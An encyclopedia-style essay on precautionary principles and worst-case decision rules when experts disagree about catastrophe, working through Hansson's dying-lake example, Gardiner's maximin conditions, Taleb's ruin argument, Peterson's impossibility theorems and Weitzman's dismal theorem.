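# Worst-case reasoning and precautionary rules when experts disagree about catastrophe

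## What precautionary rules are and why disagreement makes them hard to apply

A precautionary principle is any rule that allows or requires protective measures against a serious threat before science has established that the threat is real. People often shorten it to "better safe than sorry". *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces the idea back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* notes that it has become common in international agreements since the 1980s, on matters from chlorofluorocarbons to climate change, and ethicists now also apply it to medical genetics, terrorism and artificial intelligence. Much of its appeal comes from past failures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded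 the danger of asbestos while its link to lung disease was unproven, and when the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Precautionary rules are hardest to apply when qualified people disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen. A catastrophe here is a harm so large or irreversible that ordinary gains do not obviously make up for it. Often it is a tail scenario, an outcome thought unlikely but far worse than the expected course of events. Decision-makers can raise a false alarm, taking precautions against a harm that was not real, or miss a warning, failing to act on a harm that was. Supporters of precaution think that ordinary regulation produces too many missed warnings. But Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, holds that any defensible version of the idea must recognize that precaution has moral drawbacks, as does the lack of it, since every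 measure against a risk brings burdens and risks of its own.

### The Rio and Wingspread texts

One of the two formulations that recur throughout the literature is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted that June. Under this principle, states are to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

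In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a more demanding rule. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this rule, society should take precautions whenever an activity could damage people's health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the links between cause and effect. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The rule also requires an open and democratic process that includes the people the activity may affect and examines the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

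A government could comply with Rio and still do nothing, as long as it gave a reason other than scientific doubt, such as that the measure costs too much or that the damage is minor and reversible. Wingspread removes most of these reasons. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or the measure to pass a cost test, and it calls for action, where Rio only rules out an excuse for inaction. Sandin and colleagues regard this as a difference in kind, between a rule about which arguments are valid and a rule about what to do. They think the Rio type has little philosophical substance, since it bars little more than arguing from ignorance, which logicians already count as a fallacy. That may underrate it, because a rule against a fallacy is useful where officials commit the fallacy, and the asbestos record suggests that they do.

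Steel describes a dilemma that critics have drawn from this contrast. On a weak reading, the principle is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. On a strong reading, society must take precautions against every serious hazard that is scientifically plausible. The principle then defeats itself, because regulations also carry plausible hazards, such as crop failure after a pesticide ban. Steel responds by requiring proportionality, which has two parts. No version of the principle may count against the precaution it supports, and the decision-maker must choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

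### Harm, evidence and remedy

Precautionary principles vary, but they all specify a harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. The economist Alan Randall, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a general form in which society should invoke a remedy more potent than R if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T. Sandin and colleagues add a fourth element, which is whether the remedy is mandatory or merely permitted.

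Both texts leave parts of this skeleton incomplete. They give some idea of T, although people can disagree about what counts as "serious". Under both, evidence short of full certainty can be enough, but neither sets a minimum for E. This minimum is known as the plausibility threshold, or the de minimis requirement. Without one, a principle can forbid every option, since taking tomorrow off work might, by some freakish chain of events, start a world war, and so might going in. Sandin and colleagues, who use a similar example, reply that no authoritative version of the principle goes that far, but they concede that most versions do not specify the evidence they require. A rare exception was Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation, which called for a "reasonable scientific foundation".

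The blanks also depend on one another. Slight evidence may justify a cheap measure that officials can later withdraw, but it would seem weak grounds for a permanent ban. Randall would accept even weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence, as a monitored restriction might.

### Rules for action, for evidence and for procedure

People who invoke "the precautionary principle" may mean a rule for action or a rule for evidence. A rule for action picks a course, such as banning a substance or building a sea wall. A rule for evidence governs what decision-makers accept as a basis for choosing. Scientists normally guard against asserting an effect that does not exist, because a false finding misleads later research. A regulator who applies the same standard will miss real dangers, so many defenders of precaution hold that regulators should tolerate more false alarms to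 miss fewer dangers. Toxicologists do something similar when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. The factor is a working assumption to be dropped when better data arrive, and using it does not require believing that people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats. John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that discounting evidence in only one direction will distort beliefs over time. This is a fair objection to a rule for scientists, but a weaker one to a default that only regulators use.

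Rules of procedure concern how people reach the decision, and the best known is the burden of proof. The Science and Environmental Health Network wrote that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness. Taken literally, that would stop nearly everything, so it is more defensible to read it as requiring proponents to show safety to a stated standard, rather than requiring opponents to show harm. Where the burden lies also affects how much people learn about the risks. A company has a reason to run tests if it must demonstrate safety, but may prefer not to run them if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

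The Wingspread statement contains all of these, which partly explains why people who argue about it are often arguing about different parts of it. For example, a person can accept its open procedure and reject its call for action.

### What the decision-maker knows

Rules for action differ in how much information they need, so which rules can be applied depends on what is known. Decision theorists call a situation "risk" when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, as they roughly are for an insurer with decades of records on house fires. They call it "uncertainty" when the outcomes are known but the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. A third state is ignorance of what could happen at all. The manufacturers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the 1930s had not considered that these chemicals might damage the ozone layer.

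Writers use the key terms differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some use "ignorance" for a complete lack of probabilities, even when the outcomes are known. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists other technical senses of "risk", including an unwanted event, its cause and its probability.

Disagreement adds a further difficulty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Under this definition, a person who has to act on experts' conflicting advice is in deep uncertainty even if each expert is quite sure of the answer.

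Some people doubt that a lack of solid probabilities calls for special rules. Dominic Roser, whose argument appears in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, holds that policymakers almost always have some probabilities, if only subjective ones, and should use the best they have, even if those are poor. Roser still thinks that precautionary intuitions deserve to be followed. The dispute is partly about how poor an estimate can be before using it is worse than having no estimate.

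### The dying lake

Three rules for action come up repeatedly. The expected value rule picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, minimax regret requires numerical values, and the expected value rule requires both numerical values and probabilities.

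In a 1997 paper on the limits of precaution, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case that distinguishes them. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate or leave the lake alone. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake and nothing else will. Others think the lake will recover anyway. A third group expects it to die whatever anyone does. All agree that iron acetate will harm land animals that drink the water, though this is less serious than losing the lake. We can score the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

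| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of adding iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Value of doing nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Regret from adding iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret from doing nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A follower of maximin compares the worst outcomes, −17 for treating the lake and −12 for leaving it alone, and does nothing. A follower of minimax regret calculates how far each option falls short of the better one in each column, then picks the option with the smaller maximum regret. The maximum is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone, so under this rule the authorities should add the iron acetate.

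The treatment costs 5 whichever opinion is right, and it gains 12 only if it works. If p is the probability that it works, treatment has the higher expected value when 12p is greater than 5, so p must exceed 5/12, or about 42 per cent. How the remaining probability divides between the other two opinions makes no difference. If the three opinions are equally likely, the expected values are −9 for treatment and −8 for doing nothing, so the expected-value rule favours leaving the lake untreated.

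Writers disagree about which of these choices is the precautionary one. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke argued in 1993 for minimax regret, because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson defended maximin, because he took precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Steel concludes that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to both rules, since they contradict each other. Stephen Gardiner confines maximin to cases that meet several restrictive conditions.

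The Rio and Wingspread texts do not settle the matter either. Under Rio, the authorities could not cite the scientists' disagreement as a reason to withhold the treatment. But adding iron acetate also threatens the environment, so under Wingspread its proponents would bear the burden of proof. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, concludes that precaution has to work symmetrically, which here means examining the treatment as suspiciously as the problem it is meant to solve.

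The choice can depend on which opinions the table includes. If the authorities dismiss the view that the lake will die anyway, the worst outcome of treatment becomes −5, against −12 for doing nothing, and maximin favours treatment. The original verdict against treatment rested entirely on that one opinion. Minimax regret has the same weakness, because without the opinion that treatment works, the authorities have nothing to regret in leaving the lake alone. Whoever decides which opinions to include can therefore reverse the choice without changing any scientist's mind. Hansson accepts that decision-makers have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, but finds it difficult to draw the line in a principled way.

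Another difficulty is deciding how much weight each admitted opinion should carry. Under maximin and minimax regret, it makes no difference whether forty specialists hold a view or one does. Expected value can account for such differences, but the share of specialists who hold a view is not the probability that it is correct, and forty people who rely on the same flawed survey may provide little more evidence than one. However, the authorities only need to judge whether p is above or below 5/12, not estimate it exactly.

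People can also disagree about how bad each harm is. A farmer whose cattle drink from the lake might put the harm to animals at 7 rather than 5. The largest regret from treatment then rises to 7, the largest from doing nothing falls to 5, and minimax regret favours leaving the lake alone. Expected value would now favour treatment only if its probability of success were above 7/12. Maximin is oddly insensitive to the size of this harm. If the list includes the opinion that the lake will die anyway, even slight harm to the animals rules out the treatment.

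The table also omits the option of putting off the decision to gather better information, which Munthe describes as always available. Whether waiting does harm depends on the point in dispute. It does none if the lake will recover or die regardless of treatment, but if the treatment works, the lake may be lost in the meantime.

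## Putting the avoidance of catastrophe first

Maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, is the simplest rule that lets a possible catastrophe override every ordinary gain. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) recalls that from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s the prevailing opinion favoured maximin or a related rule for choices under uncertainty. Theorists then moved to expected value because maximin and its relatives often recommended choices no sensible person would make.

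Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires flying there at once. The worst outcome of the first offer is a poor job, and the worst outcome of the second is death in a plane crash. A follower of maximin must therefore stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. The same reasoning would stop people from crossing streets or driving over bridges. Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the choice should shrink too, but under maximin its influence stays the same until the chance is exactly zero.

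Harsanyi was attacking John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would use maximin. Rawls thought the rule reasonable only under special conditions. Harsanyi agreed that such situations exist, but added that they are exactly the situations in which maximizing expected value would lead to the same choice, or one almost as good. A defender of maximin therefore has to say where the rule is reasonable and why maximizing expected value would not be enough there.

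### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took up the first task in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using criteria from Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, decision-makers should follow maximin when four conditions hold together:

1. They cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
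3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The Chicago job fails the first condition, because accident records give a fair estimate of the risk of flying. It also fails the second, because the New Yorker cares a great deal about having a better job. Crossing the street fails for the same reasons. The third condition excludes cases in which the worst outcomes barely differ. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is one point better, but if an outcome of 5 is tolerable, Gardiner's rule does not apply. The fourth condition excludes far-fetched scenarios, though it needs a plausibility threshold.

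Gardiner uses buying insurance as an everyday example that fits the rule. The premium costs the householder little, and going without could mean losing the house. He also thinks the rule fits climate change, and that people who disagree about climate precautions mostly accept the rule but disagree about whether its conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes count as unacceptable.

The case for putting the avoidance of catastrophe first depends heavily on the second condition, which has a stronger and a weaker reading. On the stronger reading, which the economist Jonathan Aldred adopts, some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On the weaker reading, the gains at stake are merely small. Suppose the safe option is worth 0, and the risky option brings a loss of L with probability p and a gain of g otherwise. The safe option then has the higher expected value whenever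 p is greater than g/(g + L). If the loss is a thousand times as large as the gain, that means any probability of loss above about 1 in 1,000.

This supports Harsanyi's concession. It also suggests why someone might need the rule, since experts who put the probability of disaster at 1 per cent and experts who put it at 30 per cent can agree on the precaution without settling their dispute. But Gardiner's rule will go wrong if the true probability is below g/(g + L), and under his first condition nobody can check whether it is. Only the test of realism guards against this error.

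### Acting without probabilities

The philosopher Henry Shue applies a similar argument to climate policy. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, reconstruct it as a choice between an ambitious policy, which brings the world's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero soon, and an unambitious one. Shue's case for the ambitious policy rests on these claims:

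- Delay could realistically lead to catastrophe, which here means the end of civilization or of humanity.
- Nobody knows how probable that is.
- Governments can carry out the ambitious policy in a way that is acceptable to the people it affects.
- The consequences of choosing wrongly would be irreversible.

If all this is true, Shue thinks it wrong to gamble, whatever the probability turns out to be.

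Shue's argument differs from Rawls's in who bears the loss. Rawls's people protect themselves, whereas in Shue's case people alive now would enjoy the savings from delay and later generations would suffer the catastrophe, which Shue regards as exploitation. Gardiner's second condition therefore becomes a moral question of whether people may put others in danger to keep gains they would otherwise give up, rather than whether they care about those gains.

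Rupert Read, a philosopher at the University of East Anglia, goes further and argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that the less people know about a threat of this kind, the more urgent precaution becomes. Someone who distrusts climate models should be more worried, since the models may be wrong in either direction. This holds when, as Read specifies, the possible harm is open-ended and the possible gain is small. If errors in both directions matter equally, they cancel out, and greater uncertainty is no reason for more precaution.

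Steigleder and colleagues reply that Rawls could stipulate two well-defined options because he was describing a thought experiment. Climate policy has no single decision-maker. A government that pushes through unpopular measures may lose power to one that abandons them, and polluting industries may move abroad. They also think no one knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system for the whole world would look like, or how to build it in time. If the measures carry grave risks of their own, maximin has no safe option to select. They conclude that climate ethics should give up the argument from catastrophe altogether. That seems too strong, since the objection is much weaker against a single measure whose costs and side effects are well understood.

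Daniel Steel's requirement of proportionality addresses remedies that are themselves dangerous. Its first part, consistency, rules out any version of the precautionary principle that would also recommend against its own remedy. If officials want to ban a pesticide to protect pollinating insects, and it is equally plausible that the ban would cause famine, they must use a different version. They could demand stronger evidence or choose a milder remedy, such as forbidding spraying while crops are in flower.

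Consistency answers the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that strict precaution forbids every course of action. But if the evidence for both catastrophes is equally good, and every remedy for one makes the other more likely, officials will need some other way to choose.

### Repeated risks and ruin

Another argument for putting catastrophe first does use probabilities. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery. Examples include a gambler losing everything and a species going extinct.

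Suppose an activity carries a probability p of ruin each time people do it. The chance of surviving n times is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the probability of ruin is about 10 per cent after 1,000 repetitions, 63 per cent after 10,000 and more than 99.99 per cent after 100,000. For any p above zero, the probability of ruin approaches certainty as n grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that judging such risks one at a time is a mistake. If a small risk of ruin seems reasonable as a one-off, the next will seem reasonable too, and a society that accepts them all will eventually be ruined.

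The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the exposures continue indefinitely. If people learn from experience and halve the risk each time, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total probability of ruin never exceeds 1 in 5,000, no matter how many exposures there are. The formula also does not show that a single exposure is intolerable. Taleb and colleagues write that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", but this is true only of risks that people take repeatedly.

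Disagreement among experts also changes the result. Suppose one group thinks an activity is harmless, another thinks it carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin each time, and a decision-maker considers the two views equally probable. As people repeat the activity, the probability of ruin approaches one half rather than certainty, because repetition adds no danger if the first group is right. That is still an appalling risk, but it now depends on the probability that the pessimists are right, which is what the experts dispute.

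Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on repetition. They measure harm by its duration as well as its extent, so they count harm that lasts forever as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite gain can offset. But refusing an activity may also carry some risk of ruin. For example, a society that gives up a technology might lack it when a pandemic arrives. Expected harm is then infinite whether the society accepts or refuses the technology, so we cannot use it to rank the two choices.

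The paper avoids this result by treating some risks as practically zero. On this argument, ordinary natural risks are not risks of global ruin, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Read makes the related point that people who stay at home forever for fear of traffic expose themselves to other dangers, such as the effects of never exercising, so precaution has to consider what is safer on balance. This is sensible, but it brings back the weighing of one risk against another. Read accepts that such risks are partly calculable, but insists that people must make most decisions of this kind by values and rules of thumb.

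Taleb and colleagues also limit their principle to harm that could spread worldwide and never be undone. Elsewhere, they regard precaution as one consideration among others, as it was with cigarettes before the proof of harm was complete. They don't apply the principle to nuclear energy, because they consider its possible harm comparatively limited and better understood, but they do apply it to genetically modified organisms and call for severe limits on them. This conclusion depends largely on how they classify the risk, so a crop scientist who thinks a modified plant could do only local damage can accept all the mathematics and still reject the limits.

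The philosopher Mariam Thalos doubts that any one rule could capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) is a reply to Gardiner, who had claimed that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. Thalos argues that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better. A ship's crew, for example, might slow down in fog, post a lookout and keep a second harbour within reach. These measures belong to different stages of dealing with a danger, and it makes little sense to rank them as weaker or stronger forms of the same thing. This weakens Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution, but it does not show that his rule gives bad advice when its four conditions hold.

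### Peterson's impossibility results

Even a carefully limited rule might conflict with other things that rational people accept. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger precaution, and allows that the boundary may be vague. He states conditions that any reasonable rule for action should meet, and proves in two theorems that precautionary rules cannot meet them all.

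The rule in the first theorem is to choose whichever act is less likely to be fatal, and to treat acts as equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. In the following hypothetical case, the effects of two drugs depend on which of three conditions the patient has.

| | Condition 1 (60 per cent) | Condition 2 (30 per cent) | Condition 3 (10 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Death |
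| Drug B | Partial recovery | Full recovery | Death |

Each drug has a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient, so under the rule they are equally good. But drug A offers a 60 per cent chance of full recovery and drug B only 30 per cent, and any patient would prefer A. Under Peterson's covariance condition, an act is better, other things being equal, if its worse outcomes are less likely, so A is better than B. Nobody can consistently hold both the rule and the covariance condition. The exact percentages don't matter, as long as condition 1 is more likely than condition 2.

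A supporter of precaution can respond by dropping the second clause. The patient would then compare the risks of death first and, finding them equal, let the odds of recovery decide. This is an easy fix, so the first theorem is a serious problem only for a rule that ignores everything but the likelihood of disaster.

The second theorem concerns a much weaker rule, which favours the act less likely to be fatal only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one act is "sufficiently" more likely than the other to be fatal. Peterson thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject this rule, but he proved that it is inconsistent with three other conditions taken together. Under dominance, an act is not worse than another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world. Total order requires that people can rank any two acts and that their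 rankings are not circular. The third, which he named Archimedes, requires that changes in the likelihood of fatal outcomes can compensate for changes in the likelihood of other outcomes.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble, adapted from Steel, that has four equally likely results: winning 10, winning 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from winning 10 to winning 5 lowers the gamble's expected value by half a point. Moving ten percentage points from losing 10 to losing 5 exactly offsets this. Reversing both changes means accepting a higher chance of the worst result in return for a higher chance of the best one.

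People regularly accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for other benefits. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in a London drug trial became critically ill after receiving a new antibody. In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, Peterson (2007) argues that clinical trials must continue because their benefits outweigh such risks, and that a precautionary rule for action would prohibit most trials.

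The conflict can arise through a series of small steps. Suppose officials think a one-percentage-point difference in the risk of disaster is large enough for precaution to settle the matter. A new policy would raise the risk by a tenth of a point and bring a large benefit, and they judge the trade worthwhile. They then judge nine more such policies worthwhile, one after another, and the risk rises by a full point. Each package of policies was at least as good as the one before it, so the tenth should be at least as good as the starting point. Yet the precautionary rule ranks the starting point higher. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves a version of this result. Given a further technical assumption, anyone who accepts both the rule and such trades will have preferences that are not transitive and can form a cycle.

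Peterson proposes abandoning precaution as a rule for action but keeping it as a rule for evidence. He thinks the rule for evidence would have been enough in the London trial, because researchers who presumed the antibody dangerous until good evidence showed otherwise would not have given it to all six volunteers at almost the same time.

### Objections and a stronger theorem

Boyer-Kassem objects first that the theorems require a list of possible outcomes, but precaution matters most when nobody can draw one up. Before scientists linked "mad cow disease" to a fatal brain disease in people, nobody would have listed the human disease as a possible outcome. The objection limits where the theorems apply, but it offers little guidance, because a rule for choosing between acts is hard to apply when nobody can say what the acts might lead to.

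He also argues that Peterson's weak rule misrepresents precaution, because it compares only the likeliest fatal outcome of each act. His example is a leaking nuclear plant that can be repaired in two ways. Suppose, for illustration, that one method would kill the repair team in a single scenario with a probability of 10 per cent, while the other would kill them in any of five scenarios, each with a probability of 5 per cent. The rule favours the second method because 5 is less than 10, although that method's total risk is 25 per cent. Stefánsson answers that scenarios with the same outcomes should count as one, which removes the anomaly. He admits that cases with several different fatal outcomes could still cause trouble, so he confines the rule to acts with one fatal outcome each. That is enough for his purpose, because a general principle cannot be right if it gives wrong answers in simple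 cases.

Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedean condition. The idea behind precaution, as Peterson describes it, is that people should avoid some outcomes even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Anyone who believes this already denies that better odds of ordinary goods can make up for a greater risk of catastrophe, so the theorem shows only that precaution conflicts with a condition its supporters reject. Boyer-Kassem adds that many values cannot easily be compared. If it is unfair to balance money in one place against lives in another, a theory of choice should not assume that everything can be traded off against everything else.

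In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), the philosopher Rush Stewart tests whether unclear probabilities or incomparable values make it possible to avoid Peterson's two conflicts. He allows some events to be neither more likely than, less likely than, nor as likely as others. He also drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options, and assumes only that they can pick one or more acceptable options from any set. Both conflicts still arise, and they no longer depend on dominance or total order. In the first, the precautionary rule and the covariance condition are inconsistent on their own.

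In the second, Stewart reduces the Archimedean condition to the very modest claim that, for at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, exactly one of which is catastrophic, it is acceptable to choose the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Under the precautionary rule, that is never acceptable. This contradiction supports Boyer-Kassem's point that the two views conflict directly. But the result also rules out his proposed way of avoiding the conflict. Someone can believe that lives and money are not comparable in general and still think that a large enough benefit would justify a somewhat greater risk in one case, which is enough to contradict the rule.

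Gardiner's principle is less exposed to these results than the others. The results apply where people can at least say which of two acts is more likely to end in disaster, and Stefánsson notes that they have no bearing on complete ignorance. Gardiner's first condition limits his rule to cases where this knowledge is missing or very insecure. His second condition also helps, because the conflict arises only when a gain is large enough to be worth some risk, and his rule applies only if people care little about the available gains. But these conditions also narrow the rule's scope, and Stefánsson thinks that people are almost never completely ignorant of likelihoods. Steel applies his principle more widely, even in some cases where the probabilities are known, so it conflicts with the results in more cases. According to Stefánsson, Steel takes the theorems to show which principles of standard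 decision theory a supporter of precaution must reject.

### Ranking catastrophe above everything else

The most thorough way to restore consistency is to deny that ordinary gains can ever compensate for a greater risk of catastrophe. Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches have developed a rule of this kind, under which decision-makers avoid catastrophe first and maximize expected value second, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. The rule is compatible with the covariance condition, since the odds of ordinary outcomes break ties, but adopting it means rejecting the Archimedean condition.

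Under this rule, any increase in the risk of catastrophe, however tiny, outweighs any benefit, however large. A cure for every cancer would not justify an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. Because exact ties between risks are rare, the second step would seldom apply, and ordinary goods would hardly ever affect a decision. Harsanyi's objection about continuity applies here in full. Few people seem willing to live by such a rule. Stefánsson observes that most people who know of warnings about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence still support research on it, because of benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses. But some of them may not believe the warnings, which weakens this evidence.

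Strict priority is especially awkward when experts disagree. If even the smallest difference in catastrophic risk decides the choice, someone has to establish which option is less risky, and two experts whose estimates differ by one chance in a million may give opposite advice. The rule also requires a line between catastrophes and other harms. Two harms close to that line may be almost equally bad, yet other considerations could outweigh only the one that falls below it.

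Most defenders of precaution therefore allow some exceptions, and Stefánsson examines two ways to do this. One is to ignore small differences in catastrophic risk, which leads to the circular preferences described above. The other is to ignore catastrophic risk altogether while it stays below some threshold. This avoids circular preferences, but regulators can no longer judge policies separately. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and twenty new products each carry an independent risk of a tenth of a per cent. Each product passes on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 2 per cent. To apply the rule properly, a regulator would have to assess every product and policy it will ever consider at the same time, which no regulator can do.

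Stewart suggests applying precaution after expected value instead of before it. Decision-makers would first keep only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities. From these, they would choose the one whose lowest expected value across the reasonable assignments is highest. When reasonable assignments differ widely, many options may survive the first step, so the precautionary step settles much of the choice. If only one assignment is reasonable, the rule reduces to maximizing expected value. Committed supporters of precaution may think this concedes too much, because the rule excludes even an option that is by far the safest if it is not the best on any reasonable assignment.

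Others would give bad outcomes extra weight but not absolute priority. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the best basis for precaution is the view that people should pay more attention to worse scenarios even when they know the probabilities exactly. On this view, a large enough gain could still outweigh a small risk of catastrophe, but it would have to be larger than the expected value rule requires.

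## Weighing every outcome by its probability, including the worst

Supporters of the expected value rule see no need for a separate rule about catastrophe, because the ordinary calculation already includes catastrophic outcomes. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 8,000 lives a year. If society values each life at $10 million, it should be willing to pay up to $80 billion a year to remove the risk, even though the event will almost certainly not happen in any given year.

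Cost-benefit analysis expresses a policy's gains and losses in money and weights them by probability, so it shows what precaution costs. A billion dollars spent on deflecting asteroids cannot go to vaccines, and an official can use the analysis to compare the two. The method counts a death from banning a useful medicine the same as a death from approving a harmful one, so it avoids Sunstein's objection that strict precaution forbids every course of action. It also meets Harsanyi's continuity requirement, since halving the chance of a disaster halves its weight.

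The American judge Richard Posner applied this approach to asteroid strikes, bioterrorism and global warming in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) quotes his remark that such disasters are hard to respond to rationally because their probability is low and often unknown. One of Posner's solutions, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, was to work backwards from what a government spends to the probability that spending implies. A government that spends $10 million a year against a disaster that would cost $100 trillion is acting as if the annual chance were 1 in 10 million. Officials can then ask scientists whether the real chance is higher, which is easier to answer than what the chance is. The calculation assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes only a tenth,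 the implied chance is 1 in a million.

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome advises people who lack firm probabilities to assign the best ones they can and act on the expected value. Refusing to assign a probability can amount to assigning zero. Farber reports in *Uncertainty* (2012) that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Farber blames an over-reliance on conventional risk analysis. Following Broome's advice would also have prevented the omission, since even a crude estimate would have been enough to include the attacks.

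### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman found a problem that arises even when people follow this advice perfectly. His "dismal theorem" concerns how well off people will be in about two centuries, measured by their consumption minus the damage from climate change.

If consumption growth follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of extreme losses falls very fast as the losses get larger. Statisticians call this a thin tail. But forecasters have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which can never rule out a much wider curve. A careful forecaster therefore averages over all the possible widths, weighting each according to the evidence. The averaged curve has a fat tail, which means that the probability of extreme losses falls much more slowly. More data will make the tail thinner, but no finite amount will make it thin in the technical sense, because extreme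 events are rare and the data contain few of them.

The next step uses a standard assumption about utility, economists' measure of how much consumption is worth to people. The poorer people are, the more they value an extra unit. The usual formula for this value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

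Weitzman then multiplies the probability of each fall in consumption by the value of an extra unit of consumption after that fall. Let y be the size of the fall on a logarithmic scale, so that each extra unit of y divides consumption by the same factor. For large falls, the probability shrinks roughly like 1/y^m, where m grows with the amount of data and prior knowledge, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(ηy). The product grows without limit because an exponential eventually grows faster than any power of y. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and society should apparently be willing to give up almost everything today to secure it.

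A simpler sum shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, and in general a probability of 10^(−k) of losing 10^k. Each possible loss adds 10^k × 10^(−k) = 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite, although the chance of losing anything is only about 11 per cent. Ignoring losses above a million reduces the total to 6, and ignoring losses above a billion reduces it to 9. In Weitzman's case the terms eventually grow, so the cut-off matters far more. If the losses were 20, 400, 8,000 and so on, with the same probabilities, the terms would be 2, 4, 8 and so on. The total would be about 2,000 after ten terms and about 2 million after twenty.

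Economists can remove the infinity by assuming a limit to how bad outcomes can get. Weitzman does this himself, with a minimum level of consumption that depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If η is 2 and survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is 1 per cent of present consumption, and an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today. If survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, the minimum is 0.1 per cent, and an extra unit is worth a million times as much as it is today. A tenfold disagreement about the value of survival, which nobody can measure, therefore changes the weight of the worst case a hundredfold.

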